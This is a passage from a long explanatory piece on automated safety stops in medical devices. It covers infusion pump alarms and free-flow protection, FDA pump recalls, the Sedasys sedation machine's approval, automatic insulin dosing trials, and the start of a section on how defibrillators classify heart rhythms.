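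A lower threshold shortens the delay and shrinks the surge. If the tubing swells in proportion to the pressure, halving the threshold halves both, to 15 minutes and 0.25 mL at a rate of 1 mL/h. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms, because a narrow needle or several infusions sharing one line can raise the pressure without any blockage.

According to LSUHSC's *Alaris® Pump module*, the Alaris in "Pump" mode stops at 525 mmHg when running at 30 mL/h or faster, and at a lower pressure at slower rates so that it detects blockages sooner. In "Selectable" mode, staff can set the threshold in steps of 25 mmHg. BD (2020) suggests that staff consider raising the limit by hand if a slow infusion keeps triggering the blockage alarm for no apparent reason. This is sensible for a slow saline drip, but with norepinephrine at 1 mL/h it lengthens an already dangerous delay in detecting a blockage.

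Diluting the drug often works better. If a pharmacist dilutes the norepinephrine tenfold and the pump runs at 10 mL/h, the patient gets the same dose, the alarm sounds after 3 minutes, and the surge contains a tenth as much drug. But the patient also receives ten times as much fluid, which a premature baby or someone with a failing heart may not tolerate.

The pump occasionally causes the blockage. BD (2020) describes tubing that has fused shut inside an Alaris pump after staying compressed at one spot for a long time. After restarting the pump, the nurse has to check that drops are falling in the chamber below the bag and change the tubing if they are not.

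### Free flow

Automatic stops and clamps are also meant to prevent free flow, in which gravity empties the bag into the patient at an uncontrolled rate. Free flow typically happens when someone takes the tubing out of the pump without first closing the clamp. According to the notes to the 1998 standard, a bag hanging 90 cm above the patient produces about 8.8 kilopascals at the needle, more than three times the highest pressure that staff are likely to meet in a vein.

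Suppose the heparin bag from the previous section holds 250 mL at 100 units per millilitre. At the correct 12.6 mL/h, it lasts almost 20 hours. If the tubing comes loose and the fluid runs at 1,000 mL/h, the patient receives all 25,000 units in 15 minutes. With concentrated potassium chloride, a small part of the bag could stop the heart.

Free flow has killed patients, and in 2003 the Joint Commission made protection against it one of its first national safety goals for hospitals. Under the 1998 standard, free flow must require at least two separate actions, and the first must stop the infusion and sound an alarm. A nurse who opens the pump's door by mistake therefore gets a warning before the drug can flow freely. Syringe pumps are exempt from this rule but must guard against a syringe emptying itself by siphoning. Testers also lower the outlet of the tubing by 50 cm to imitate a patient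 moving, and check that the fluid does not run freely.

The 2012 edition adds a tugging test. According to Lam, testers pull on the tubing for 15 seconds with a force of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg object, and the pull must not put the patient at unacceptable risk.

### When the stop does the harm

An overdose is usually harder to undo than a missed dose, because a drug such as potassium cannot be drawn back out of a vein. This is a good reason for a pump to stop by default on a fault when the patient can wait for the nurse.

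The 1998 standard repeatedly allows a pump to stop, on the assumption that the patient can wait. For example, after a spill, or after part of the pump falls a metre onto a hard surface, the pump must either keep working or stop and sound an alarm. Yet the notes to the standard describe a drug for severely ill patients that supports the heart's output and wears off about as fast as norepinephrine. According to the notes, ordinary unevenness in a pump's flow could set off dangerous reactions in these patients, since some pumps are off by as much as 75% over a single minute. A complete stop disturbs the flow much more than that.

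The notes on radio interference list an unpredictable stop as a hazard to patients, but give a stop with an alarm as an example of a safe failure. The only difference is that the alarm alerts someone, so the safety of the stop depends on how quickly that person arrives.

Under both editions, a nurse can silence a hospital pump's alarm for up to two minutes. If the norepinephrine has stopped, the patient loses over 40% of the drug in that time. After five minutes, a plausible time for finding and programming a replacement pump, a quarter remains. Once the infusion restarts, the gap to the old level only halves every two and a half minutes.

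Needless alarms make a slow response more likely. FDA's guidance mentions users who miss or ignore alarms because of background noise or frequent nuisance alarms, users who muffle the speaker, and users who pause a pump and forget to restart it. For pumps that patients carry, the 1998 standard addresses this last problem with an alarm that sounds when the pump has been on standby for more than an hour.

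Hospitals can do much to limit the harm when a pump stops. When FDA launched its infusion pump initiative in 2010, it advised clinicians to plan for pump failures. For drugs such as norepinephrine, that can mean keeping a spare pump by the bed, or starting the next syringe in a second pump before the first runs out. Both measures take extra equipment and nursing time, but they reduce the delay in treatment.

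### FDA's 2010 initiative

The FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, including more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). A report does not establish that the pump caused the death.

Of the 87 recalls in the same period, 14 were Class I, the most serious category, meaning there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, meaning any harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote.

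In its white paper, FDA blamed many of the problems on poor design and engineering rather than on users, and found them across manufacturers and types of pump. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, some sounded one when nothing had, and some had batteries that failed early. One software fault, a "key bounce", sometimes registered a single press of zero as two, turning 10 into 100. A hard limit might catch that error. The paper does not give separate counts for reports of too much drug and too little, so its counts don't show whether needless stops or uncontrolled flow did more harm.

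FDA concluded that dealing with failures mostly one at a time was not working. It wrote to every pump maker, offered to analyse their software code before reviewing new devices, and drafted new guidance that asked for much more detailed engineering evidence.

The best-known enforcement action came a week after FDA issued the draft. On 30 April 2010, the agency told Baxter to recall and destroy all of its Colleague pumps in use in the United States, about 200,000, after the company had long failed to correct serious problems, according to Medical Device Network. FDA's white paper cites an estimate of just over two million external infusion pumps in American healthcare settings in 2006, so the recall covered roughly one in ten. Removing that many pumps is also risky because hospitals still need a way to deliver the drugs.

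FDA had planned to turn the draft guidance into a binding regulation, but the final 2014 version contains recommendations instead. Under the guidance, FDA may inspect a maker's factory before clearing a new pump and can withhold clearance if the inspection goes badly. The guidance cites a "dramatic increase" in Class I pump recalls since 2003 as the reason for this.

FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, a later account, calls the initiative a success because the agency carried out its planned actions. That is a weak measure because it does not show that fewer patients were harmed. Serious recalls continued. In 2020, BD recalled the Alaris pump over problems including software faults that could delay or interrupt an infusion, and FDA did not clear an updated version until July 2023.

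### Treating the stop as a hazard

The 2014 guidance recommends that makers submit a "safety case", a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim that the maker has dealt with a particular danger. Makers should cover false alarms and missed ones. The guidance also asks them to consider dangers that the safety mechanism itself creates, and divides these into four groups. All four apply to automatic stops:

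- The pump does not stop when it should, for example because a dirty sensor misses a bubble.
- The stop is itself unsafe, as when it cuts off a drug that is keeping up the patient's blood pressure.
- The stop comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. A blockage alarm that takes half an hour is too late.
- The stop ends too soon or lasts too long. A nurse may restart the pump with air still in the line, or nobody may come.

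The international standard has moved in the same direction. The 1998 edition's only specific protection against giving too little drug concerned blocked lines, and it suggested stopping the pump and sounding an alarm. Lam notes that the 2012 edition also requires makers to address the risk of underinfusion from any cause. Makers do this through their own risk analysis, which the certifier inspects, so the standard sets no maximum time a patient may go without the drug.

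By 2021, the standard was falling behind how hospitals use pumps, according to Medtech Insight's *Infusion Pump Testing Takes Center Stage In TIR Guidance From AAMI*. AAMI, an American association that writes standards for medical equipment, published a report that year on testing pumps under a wider range of clinical conditions.

A better pump could vary its response with the drug. Pumps with a drug library already record which drug the nurse selects, so they could allow a slightly larger bubble before interrupting norepinephrine, or sound a more urgent alarm when it stops. An immediate stop would still be right for potassium chloride. However, the hospital would have to choose settings for each drug, and those settings would not apply to infusions that a nurse runs outside the library.

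## Pumps that stop on signs from the patient, and the step to automatic insulin dosing

A pump that stops only for air, a blocked line or a flat battery keeps running when the dose becomes too much for the patient. Some pumps also monitor the patient's breathing, oxygen or blood sugar, and hold back the drug when a reading becomes dangerous. Opioid and sedation pumps still do little more than this. Insulin pumps began the same way, but since 2017 Americans have been able to buy ones that also raise the dose automatically.

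### Opioid pumps that pause

With patient-controlled analgesia, a patient recovering from surgery presses a button for a small dose of morphine or a similar opioid. The pump then does not respond to further presses for a few minutes. A patient who has had too much usually becomes drowsy and stops pressing, which is a further safeguard. This safeguard fails when a relative presses the button for a sleeping patient, or when the pump also runs a constant background infusion.

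Opioids suppress breathing by dulling the brain's response to carbon dioxide. A capnograph can detect this by drawing air through a thin tube under the nose, counting the breaths and measuring the carbon dioxide at the end of each one, which is normally about 35–45 mmHg. A fingertip oxygen sensor gives a later warning if the patient is breathing extra oxygen, because the blood can stay well oxygenated for some time after breathing slows.

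On the Alaris pump, a hospital can connect these monitors to the opioid module and set limits for the readings, such as a minimum of eight breaths a minute. When a reading crosses its limit, the pump pauses the opioid and sounds an alarm. Pressing the button does nothing until a nurse has checked the patient and restarted the infusion.

The pause prevents only future doses. Morphine takes 15 minutes or more to reach its full effect, so a patient's breathing may get worse after the pump has stopped. Someone still has to wake the patient, open the airway or give naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids. A needless pause leaves the patient in some pain, which is much less harmful than an interruption of norepinephrine.

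Needless pauses could be common, however. In the PRODIGY study, Khanna and colleagues (2020) monitored 1,335 patients receiving opioids on ordinary wards and hid the readings from staff. About 46% had at least one episode that met the study's definition of depressed breathing, yet few came to serious harm. A pump that paused at every such episode would interrupt pain relief for nearly half of such patients. Looser limits would cause fewer interruptions but delay the pause for the few patients in danger. No large randomised trial has tested whether the pause saves lives, so the case for it is based on physiology and the low risk of stopping.

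### What Sedasys could do by itself

Propofol is a sedative that works within about a minute and wears off quickly, but a dose slightly above the one that relaxes patients can stop their breathing. Its US label allows only people trained in general anaesthesia to give it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse, both without that training, could give propofol to healthy or mildly ill adults during a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper gut.

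According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the machine measured oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide, breathing rate, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was responsive by playing a sound and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze.

| Situation | What Sedasys did | What it left to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Calculated an opening dose from the patient's weight and the chosen rate, and gave it over three minutes; refused to run without oxygen | Choosing the rate, up to 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute at first |
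| Sedation too light | Blocked a rate increase within three minutes of the last one, and limited increases according to the patient's responses | Raising the rate, or pressing a button for an extra dose |
| Early warning, such as oxygen saturation of 92% | Suspended the propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate once the reading recovered | Checking the patient |
| Breathing stopped, or saturation of 85% | Stopped the propofol | Treating the patient and restarting the drug |
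| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure | Sounded an alarm and kept running | Deciding whether to stop |

Sedasys could therefore restart the drug after a mild warning, but only at a reduced dose. After a serious warning, a person had to restart it. Low blood pressure did not make Sedasys stop the drug, because the cause might be a fainting reflex, which calls for a different treatment. Sedasys also raised the oxygen flow automatically, from 2 litres a minute to as many as 12.

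The automatic stop applied only to the steady infusion. During a serious alarm, the clinician could still press for an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram. The machine warned against it if the patient was short of oxygen or not breathing, but enforced only a 90-second gap between presses. In the main trial, clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and the extra doses supplied 27% of all the propofol used in them.

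### How one trial led to a refusal and an approval

The main trial randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight US centres in 2007 to Sedasys or to usual care, in which a nurse gave midazolam and an opioid by hand. It scored each patient on how far and how long oxygen saturation fell below 90%. In colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with usual care (p = 0.004). In examinations of the upper gut, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.315). Colonoscopy patients recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes with Sedasys and 6.3 minutes with usual care.

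Two centres had much worse oxygen scores than the rest in both groups, but the colonoscopy result held when FDA left them out. A bigger weakness is that the two groups received different drugs. No patient received propofol from a person, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the machine and how much from propofol.

In the trial, more patients were also sedated too deeply on Sedasys (12 of 496, or 2.4%) than on usual care (5 of 504, or 1.0%). A simple comparison of the proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference is uncertain. Some of the oversedated patients did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. Nobody on Sedasys died or went to hospital.

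In May 2009, FDA's outside advisers voted 8 to 2 to approve the machine with conditions, but the agency refused. FDAnews' *J&J's Persistence With Sedasys Pays Off With Approvable Letter* (2012) dates the refusal to October 2009, while Gapinski (2016), in a magazine for surgical staff, puts it in 2010. FDA objected that unexpectedly deep sedation made it unsafe to let a wider group of people give propofol. Ethicon had proposed to train them, but no study had tested whether the training worked. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members stood to lose work to the machine, supported the refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's concerns, including that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

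Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal when FDA agreed to look again, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*. Approval came on 3 May 2013, on the same 1,000-patient trial. What had changed was the set of people around the machine:

- An independent body had developed a training course for users, with simulated emergencies.
- One trained member of the team had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, and do nothing else.
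- An anaesthesia professional had to be available on site.

FDA was prepared to drop the requirement for an anaesthesia professional if two further studies went well. One was to record how users responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would have kept the requirement. The other was to enrol 7,430 patients and show that anaesthesia professionals had to step in for fewer than 1 in 1,000. FDA now lists both studies as terminated, so nobody found out whether trained nurses could manage without an anaesthesia professional as backup.

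Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. It denied that safety was a reason, and the evidence Gapinski gathered points mainly to money. A facility could pay up to $200,000 for the machine, plus $150–200 per patient. An anaesthesia professional cost more per patient, at $600–2,000, but billed separately, whereas Sedasys came out of the facility's fixed payment for the procedure. The approval's limits on patients and settings reduced the market further. Some hospitals liked the machine, and one in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* also lists a serious recall in May 2015, made because unapproved disinfectants had damaged the plastic of the control unit. Requiring a standby anaesthesia professional was a reasonable response to the trial, but it removed most of the saving that would have led hospitals to buy the machine.

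### Insulin and the person who wears the pump

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar (glucose) from the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, seizures, coma and occasionally death. The danger is greatest at night because the person may sleep through the symptoms. Too little insulin causes high blood sugar, and a complete lack of it can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

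An insulin pump delivers a small background flow all day, called basal insulin, and larger boluses at meals or to correct a high glucose reading. The patient, or a child's parent, gives the boluses. No clinician is present, so automation replaced a decision that the patient made many times a day and could not make while asleep.

Automation became practical once pumps could receive readings from a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that sends a value every few minutes. US regulators allowed this automation in stages.

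| What the pump does alone | First US product with the feature, and the year FDA allowed it | What the patient still does |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends insulin at a low reading | MiniMed 530G (Medtronic), 2013 | Sets the background flow, gives all meal and correction doses |
| Suspends insulin when it predicts a low reading | MiniMed 670G (Medtronic), 2016 | The same |
| Raises and lowers the background flow | MiniMed 670G, in its automatic mode, 2016 | Enters meals and confirms the doses for meals and corrections |
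| Gives correction doses | Control-IQ (Tandem), 2019 | Enters meals and gives the doses for them |

### Suspending insulin at a low reading

Innolitics' *MiniMed 530G System*, an unofficial copy of FDA's approval summary, describes how the MiniMed 530G pump stops insulin. The patient chooses a threshold between 60 and 90 mg/dL (3.3 and 5.0 mmol/L). Every five minutes, the pump checks the sensor reading and sounds a siren if it is at or below the threshold. The patient can cancel the suspension and keep the insulin running. If nobody responds, the pump stops the insulin for two hours.

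After two hours the insulin restarts. If the wearer has not responded, the pump cannot suspend it again for four hours, even if the reading is still low, so the wearer goes without background insulin for at most two hours in every six. If the wearer wakes and accepts the suspension, the pump may suspend again after as little as five minutes of delivery.

The limit probably exists because sensors make mistakes. If a faulty sensor showed a low reading all night, an unlimited stop could cause ketoacidosis. But if the reading is correct and the patient is unconscious, the pump will resume insulin and lower their blood sugar further. The designers had no way to tell the two cases apart.

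Suspension is also a weak treatment for a low that has already begun. Insulin from earlier doses stays under the skin and keeps working for hours, so the patient still needs sugar. FDA's labelling accordingly describes the feature as a backup for a patient who cannot respond to the alarm, not as a way to prevent or treat low blood sugar.

Two clinical studies supported the approval, according to Innolitics. One tested the sensor in 90 people and found an average error of 13.6%, or about 10 mg/dL at a reading of 70. The other, the in-clinic ASPIRE study, used exercise to lower the blood sugar of 50 volunteers, once with the suspension feature on and once with it off. Medtronic (2012) announced that the study had met its goal for effectiveness. Garg and colleagues (2012) reported that the low lasted about 139 minutes on average with the feature on and 171 with it off. The number of sessions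 that staff had to end because of severe hypoglycaemia did not differ significantly, so the study did not establish whether the feature prevents the most dangerous lows.

Stronger evidence came from two randomised trials that tested suspension in daily life.

The ASPIRE In-Home trial (Bergenstal and colleagues, 2013) studied 247 people who had recorded low blood sugar at night. For three months, everyone wore a pump and a sensor, and half also had automatic suspension. The group with suspension had 1.5 night-time lows per week, versus 2.2 in the other group, and a combined measure of the depth and duration of the lows was 37.5% smaller. Average blood sugar, measured by the HbA1c test, was about the same in both groups. Four people had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the group without suspension. After the 1,438 occasions at night when the pump stayed off for the full two hours, the average reading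 was about 93 mg/dL, well within the normal range. This is good evidence that the stop was safe.

Ly and colleagues (2013) counted the most serious events, those in which a patient needed another person's help or had a seizure or coma. They randomly assigned 95 Australians, mostly children and young adults, to six months with either an ordinary pump or a pump with a sensor and automatic suspension. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 9.5 events per 100 patient-months with suspension and 34.2 without. However, the suspension group had 129.6 events per 100 patient-months before the trial, compared with 20.7 in the other group. The result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment, and people having an unusually bad spell tend to improve anyway. The comparison group also had no sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from the sensor's alarms. ASPIRE In-Home gives a better estimate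 of the effect of suspension alone.

### Why Europe allowed suspension earlier

Medtronic was selling a similar pump in Europe, the Paradigm Veo, by May 2010, more than three years before the US approval. Under European law at the time, a private certifier checked that a device met general safety and performance requirements, and the maker could cite published research and experience with similar devices as evidence. Suspension was a software addition to a pump already on sale. After the launch, Choudhary and colleagues (2011) tested the feature in 31 British adults for a few weeks and found that those who had been most prone to very low readings spent much less time at them.

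FDA put suspension systems in Class III, so Medtronic needed the stricter premarket approval. The agency also had no settled requirements for such systems until late in the process. It published its *Draft Guidance for Industry and Food and Drug Administration Staff* (2011) on low-glucose suspension in June 2011. That same month, diabetes researchers complained that the agency was slowing work on the artificial pancreas, according to a headline cited in Medtech Insight's *Regulatory News In Brief*. Medtronic filed the last part of its application a year later, and FDA approved the pump 15 months after that. A week before the approval, FDA sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing, which Medtronic (2013) acknowledged.

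European patients got a useful feature several years earlier, and later trials supported the decision to approve it. If those trials had instead found that the stop caused ketoacidosis, European patients would have been taking that risk without knowing it. Early approval was easier to defend for a two-hour stop, which has limited effects, than it would have been for automatic dosing.

### What FDA asked for

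FDA's final guidance of November 2012 covers three types of system, from suspension to full automation. A threshold suspend system only stops or reduces insulin. A control-to-range system also increases it, but acts only when glucose approaches an upper or lower limit. A control-to-target system adjusts insulin continuously to move glucose towards a chosen value. All three were in Class III.

The recommended studies reduce supervision step by step. Small early studies take place in a hospital, where staff can intervene. Later ones may use a hotel or a diabetes camp, and the main study takes place at home with the finished device. Adults usually take part first, because they can respond better when a device fails.

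The FDA was particularly concerned about false sensor readings, which it said could be life-threatening in an automatic system. It asked makers to test how their systems responded to readings that were too high, too low or moving in the wrong direction, and suggested entering false values by hand to do this. It also wanted tests for a blocked tube after the pump had switched off, the problem that the keep-open rate addresses in hospital pumps.

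For the main study, FDA recommended a comparison with people using the same kind of pump and sensor without the automatic control. This separates the effect of the software from that of the sensor. Makers could choose among several outcomes, such as HbA1c or time spent in low or high ranges, and could aim to show either an improvement or no worsening. Severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis must not increase. For some groups, a small rise in HbA1c might be acceptable if it came with fewer lows. FDA expected most makers to run a further study after approval, and Medtronic's post-approval study of the 530G aimed to show that using automatic suspension at home did not worsen blood sugar control.

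### Suspending insulin before the low arrives

Because insulin acts slowly, a pump that stops only after a low glucose reading stops too late to prevent low blood sugar. A predictive rule projects the recent trend in readings forward so that the pump can stop earlier. Tandem's Basal-IQ, released in the US in 2018, stops insulin if the reading is below 70 mg/dL or if it predicts a reading below 80 within 30 minutes. It restarts insulin when readings begin to rise.

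Suppose a sleeping patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute. It would fall by 60 over 30 minutes, so the predictive rule stops insulin delivery as soon as the reading drops below 140. A threshold rule set at 70 would stop it 35 minutes later. However, the predictive rule also stops insulin for some lows that would never have happened, because the patient's glucose was about to level off.

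Forlenza and colleagues (2018) tested Basal-IQ in 103 people, each of whom spent three weeks with it and three weeks with the same pump and sensor without suspension. Participants spent 2.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the feature and 3.2% without it, a difference of about nine minutes a day. Time above 180 mg/dL was similar, so the stops did not noticeably raise blood sugar.

Medtronic added predictive suspension to a pump sold in Australia and Europe in 2015, but its next US pump, the MiniMed 630G, kept the older rule. The 630G used the same suspension software as the 530G, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for the 630G. Medtronic ran no new clinical study for the 630G and relied on the 530G's data and a reanalysis of sensor recordings, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 630G System with SmartGuard(TM)*.

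### Automatic background insulin

The MiniMed 670G, which FDA approved in September 2016, was the first system sold in the US that could give more insulin than the patient had programmed. In automatic mode, it recalculated the background insulin flow every five minutes to bring glucose towards 120 mg/dL, or 150 if the patient chose a higher target for exercise. The patient still had to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and confirm the dose. Such a system is called a hybrid closed loop because a person remains responsible for the largest doses. The pump could also stop insulin when glucose was low or predicted to be low, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for a later version of the 670G.

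The main study, by Bergenstal and colleagues (2016), followed 124 people aged 14 and over through two weeks of ordinary pump use and then three months with the automatic mode at home. It had no comparison group. Time in the target range of 71–180 mg/dL rose from 66.7% to 72.2%. Time at or below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.9% to 3.3%, and HbA1c fell from 7.4% to 6.9%. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis.

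The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention that volunteers in a study receive. The safety result is also weaker than it sounds, because the participants contributed only 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 years of use in total. No severe hypoglycaemia occurred in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 9 per 100 patient-years, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Many people with type 1 diabetes have a lower rate than that without automation.

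FDA accepted this single-arm study although its guidance recommended a comparison group, and approved the pump about three months after Medtronic applied. One reason may be that the study tested the complete system at home, while the 530G's application had relied on a few hours of testing in a clinic. The agency also knew the pump, the sensor technology and the company well by then.

The instructions for the sensor show how FDA treated a person's dose differently from a machine's. According to Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, patients were not to adjust their treatment based on the sensor readings without first doing a finger-prick test. Yet in automatic mode, the pump adjusted insulin from the same readings. The difference is defensible because the pump made small changes that it could reverse five minutes later, while a patient who acted on a wrong reading might inject a large dose at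 once. An automatic system can therefore be safe with a sensor too inaccurate for a person to dose from.

Lal and colleagues (2019) followed 79 people who started using the 670G's automatic mode at one US clinic. A third had stopped using it within a year, mainly because of problems with the sensor. FDA later approved the MiniMed 770G for younger children. It adjusts background insulin in people with type 1 diabetes aged two and older, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 770G System*.

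### Automatic correction doses

Adjusting the background flow brings down a high reading slowly. Tandem's Control-IQ, which FDA authorised in December 2019, adds correction doses. The software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and changes its response according to the result:

- Below 112.5 mg/dL, it reduces the background insulin, and it stops it altogether if it predicts a value below 70.
- Between 112.5 and 160, it leaves the patient's programmed rate alone.
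- Above 160, it increases the background insulin.
- Above 180, it can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour and at 60% of the size that the patient's own settings would suggest.

The reduced size of the correction doses leaves a margin in case the prediction is wrong. A sleep setting uses a narrower target range and turns these doses off.

This step had the strongest evidence when it was authorised. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people, aged 14 to 71, to use either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without automatic control for six months. Time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell slightly. Neither group had severe hypoglycaemia, and one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

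The trial measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the correction doses contributed. Another crossover trial, by Bergenstal and colleagues (2021), comes closer to isolating their effect. It compared the 670G with a successor that gives automatic corrections, in 113 people aged 14 to 29. Time in range was 57% at the start, 63% with the 670G and 67% with the newer system. That successor became the MiniMed 780G, which went on sale in Europe in 2020. The FDA approved it on 21 April 2023, according to Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*.

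For Control-IQ, FDA also replaced premarket approval with the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of device whose risks specific rules can control. This moved automatic dosing software from Class III, the strictest class, to Class II, which includes most hospital infusion pumps. Other companies could then get 510(k) clearance if their software met those rules, as Insulet did for Omnipod 5 in 2022.

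### Whether evidence on stopping supported dosing

Each new kind of automation had its own clinical study, but earlier evidence made the next study easier. FDA encouraged makers to reuse information it already had about a pump or sensor, and years of suspension pump use showed that a sensor could control a pump reliably by radio. The 630G needed no new trial because its automatic behaviour had not changed.

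Trials of suspension pumps could not show that automatic dosing was safe, because the two kinds of pump are dangerous under different sensor errors. When a sensor reads too low, a suspension pump withholds insulin that the patient needs, and blood sugar rises over a few hours. When a sensor reads too high, a suspension pump does nothing, but an automatic dosing pump may give extra insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already falling. Even a much larger ASPIRE In-Home trial would have provided little evidence about that second error.

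The evidence did not increase steadily with the risk. FDA cleared the first automatic stop on a clinic study of 50 people, the first automatic dosing system, the 670G, on an uncontrolled home study of 124, and automatic corrections on a randomised trial of 168. The evidence was weakest for the 670G, which was also the first pump to give more insulin by itself. Later randomised trials of similar systems found better glucose control without more severe lows, so the decision looks sound in hindsight, but the data available in 2016 supported it less firmly.

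### Meals, type 2 diabetes and recalls

Meals remain the hardest part to automate. Blood sugar can rise within 15 minutes of eating, while injected insulin takes about an hour to peak. A pump that waits for the rise always acts too late, and if it compensates with a large dose, the insulin may still be working after the food has been absorbed. Most systems therefore need the patient to announce a meal beforehand.

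With the iLet, a pump from the US company Beta Bionics, the patient enters only whether a meal is the usual size, larger or smaller, and the pump calculates the dose. In a 13-week randomised trial published in 2022, HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe hypoglycaemia was somewhat more frequent with the iLet, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023.

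Fully automatic systems exist in Europe, where the Dutch company Inreda sells a device that needs no meal announcement and also delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The pump can therefore counteract excess insulin instead of merely stopping. Blauw and colleagues (2021) tested it in 23 adults, who spent about 87% of the time in the target range, compared with 54% on their usual treatment. The trial was very small, and each treatment lasted two weeks. The FDA's 2012 guidance had a category for two-hormone systems, but by the end of 2025 the agency had not cleared one, nor any system labelled for use without announcing meals.

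People with type 2 diabetes, who still make some insulin and usually have fewer severe lows, may be better candidates. Daly and colleagues (2023) gave 26 adults with type 2 a system that needed no meal announcements, and they spent 66% of the time in range, compared with 32% on their usual treatment. In the US, several of the hybrid systems now cover type 2. A later approval of the 780G, reproduced in Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System*, covers people with type 1 from age seven and adults with type 2 who need insulin.

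Recalls of these pumps have mostly involved ordinary faults of the kind that also affect pumps without automatic dosing:

- In 2020, FDA announced a Class I recall of about 322,000 Medtronic 630G and 670G pumps, because a broken ring could let the insulin cartridge come loose and deliver too much or too little. The company had received reports of more than 2,000 injuries and one death.
- Insulet corrected its Omnipod 5 phone app after it failed to register a decimal point typed as the first character, so that a dose of .5 units could become 5. This resembles the key bounce in hospital pumps, and the patient has to notice the wrong number.
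- In 2025, Tandem warned that a wiring fault in the speaker of some pumps could trigger an error that stopped the insulin. The company reported 59 injuries.

In November 2025, Abbott announced a recall of some Libre 3 glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings for long periods. The company had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths that might be connected. Many of those patients presumably decided on their own insulin doses. But a pump that relies on such a sensor would automatically reduce or stop insulin in response to the false readings, and the patient might see nothing wrong on the screen until symptoms of high blood sugar appeared. The remaining safeguards are the limits on how long the pump may withhold insulin and a finger-prick test by a patient who doubts the reading.

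## How a defibrillator decides that a shock is needed

An external defibrillator has to decide within about 20 seconds whether a shock is needed, using only the heart's electrical signal. An automatic insulin pump, by contrast, can reverse a small mistake five minutes later.

A defibrillator reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), the changing voltage between two pads on the chest. In a normal heartbeat, the lower chambers fire together and produce a narrow spike called the QRS complex. Ventricular fibrillation has no such spikes, only waves that keep changing shape. Asystole, the absence of electrical activity, produces an almost flat line. Many rhythms fall between these patterns, and the software has to classify them while people are handling the patient.

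### From the pads to the shock advice

In an application note from June 2019, Philips describes the algorithm in its AEDs in some detail. An analysis runs through five steps:

1. **Pad contact.** The device measures the electrical resistance between the pads. If it is too high, a pad is probably loose, and a voice prompt tells the rescuer to press the pads down.
2. **Noise.** The device compares the ECG with other electrical measurements from the pads. Movement tends to disturb all of them at once, so a match points to someone touching the patient. If the disturbance is larger than the heart's signal, the device stops the analysis and tells people to keep their hands off. A filter also removes the spikes of an implanted pacemaker, though not always successfully.
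3. **Features.** The software measures the rate, shape and regularity of the waves over 4.5 seconds and checks their height.
4. **Repeated votes.** It classifies each 4.5-second segment as shockable or not. One shockable segment can be enough for the device to start charging. Two non-shockable segments before any shockable one lead to advice not to shock. When the signal is noisy or changing, the device may look at more segments, for up to 17 seconds.
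5. **Charging.** This takes up to 3 seconds. The device keeps analysing in the meantime and afterwards, and cancels the shock if the rhythm stops being shockable.

The last safeguard matters because some noise gets past the second step. Philips describes a patient in asystole whose rescuer was doing rapid compressions. The device misclassified the compressions as a shockable rhythm and advised a shock, then disarmed itself when the compressions stopped and the flat line appeared.

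Rate is the simplest of the features. Faster rhythms are more likely to need a shock, but a frightened or feverish person can also have a fast heartbeat, and an infant's healthy heart can reach 250 beats a minute. The algorithm therefore also measures "conduction", which is how narrow and sharp the spikes are. A sharp spike suggests that the lower chambers are contracting together and may be pumping blood. "Stability" is how closely successive waves resemble one another, whatever the spacing between them. Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, scores as stable because its beats look alike even though they come at uneven intervals.

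The software combines the three measures. The broader and less alike the waves are, the lower the heart rate at which it will advise a shock.

| Rhythm | What the trace looks like | What the Philips algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic waves of changing shape | Advises a shock from about 135 waves a minute |
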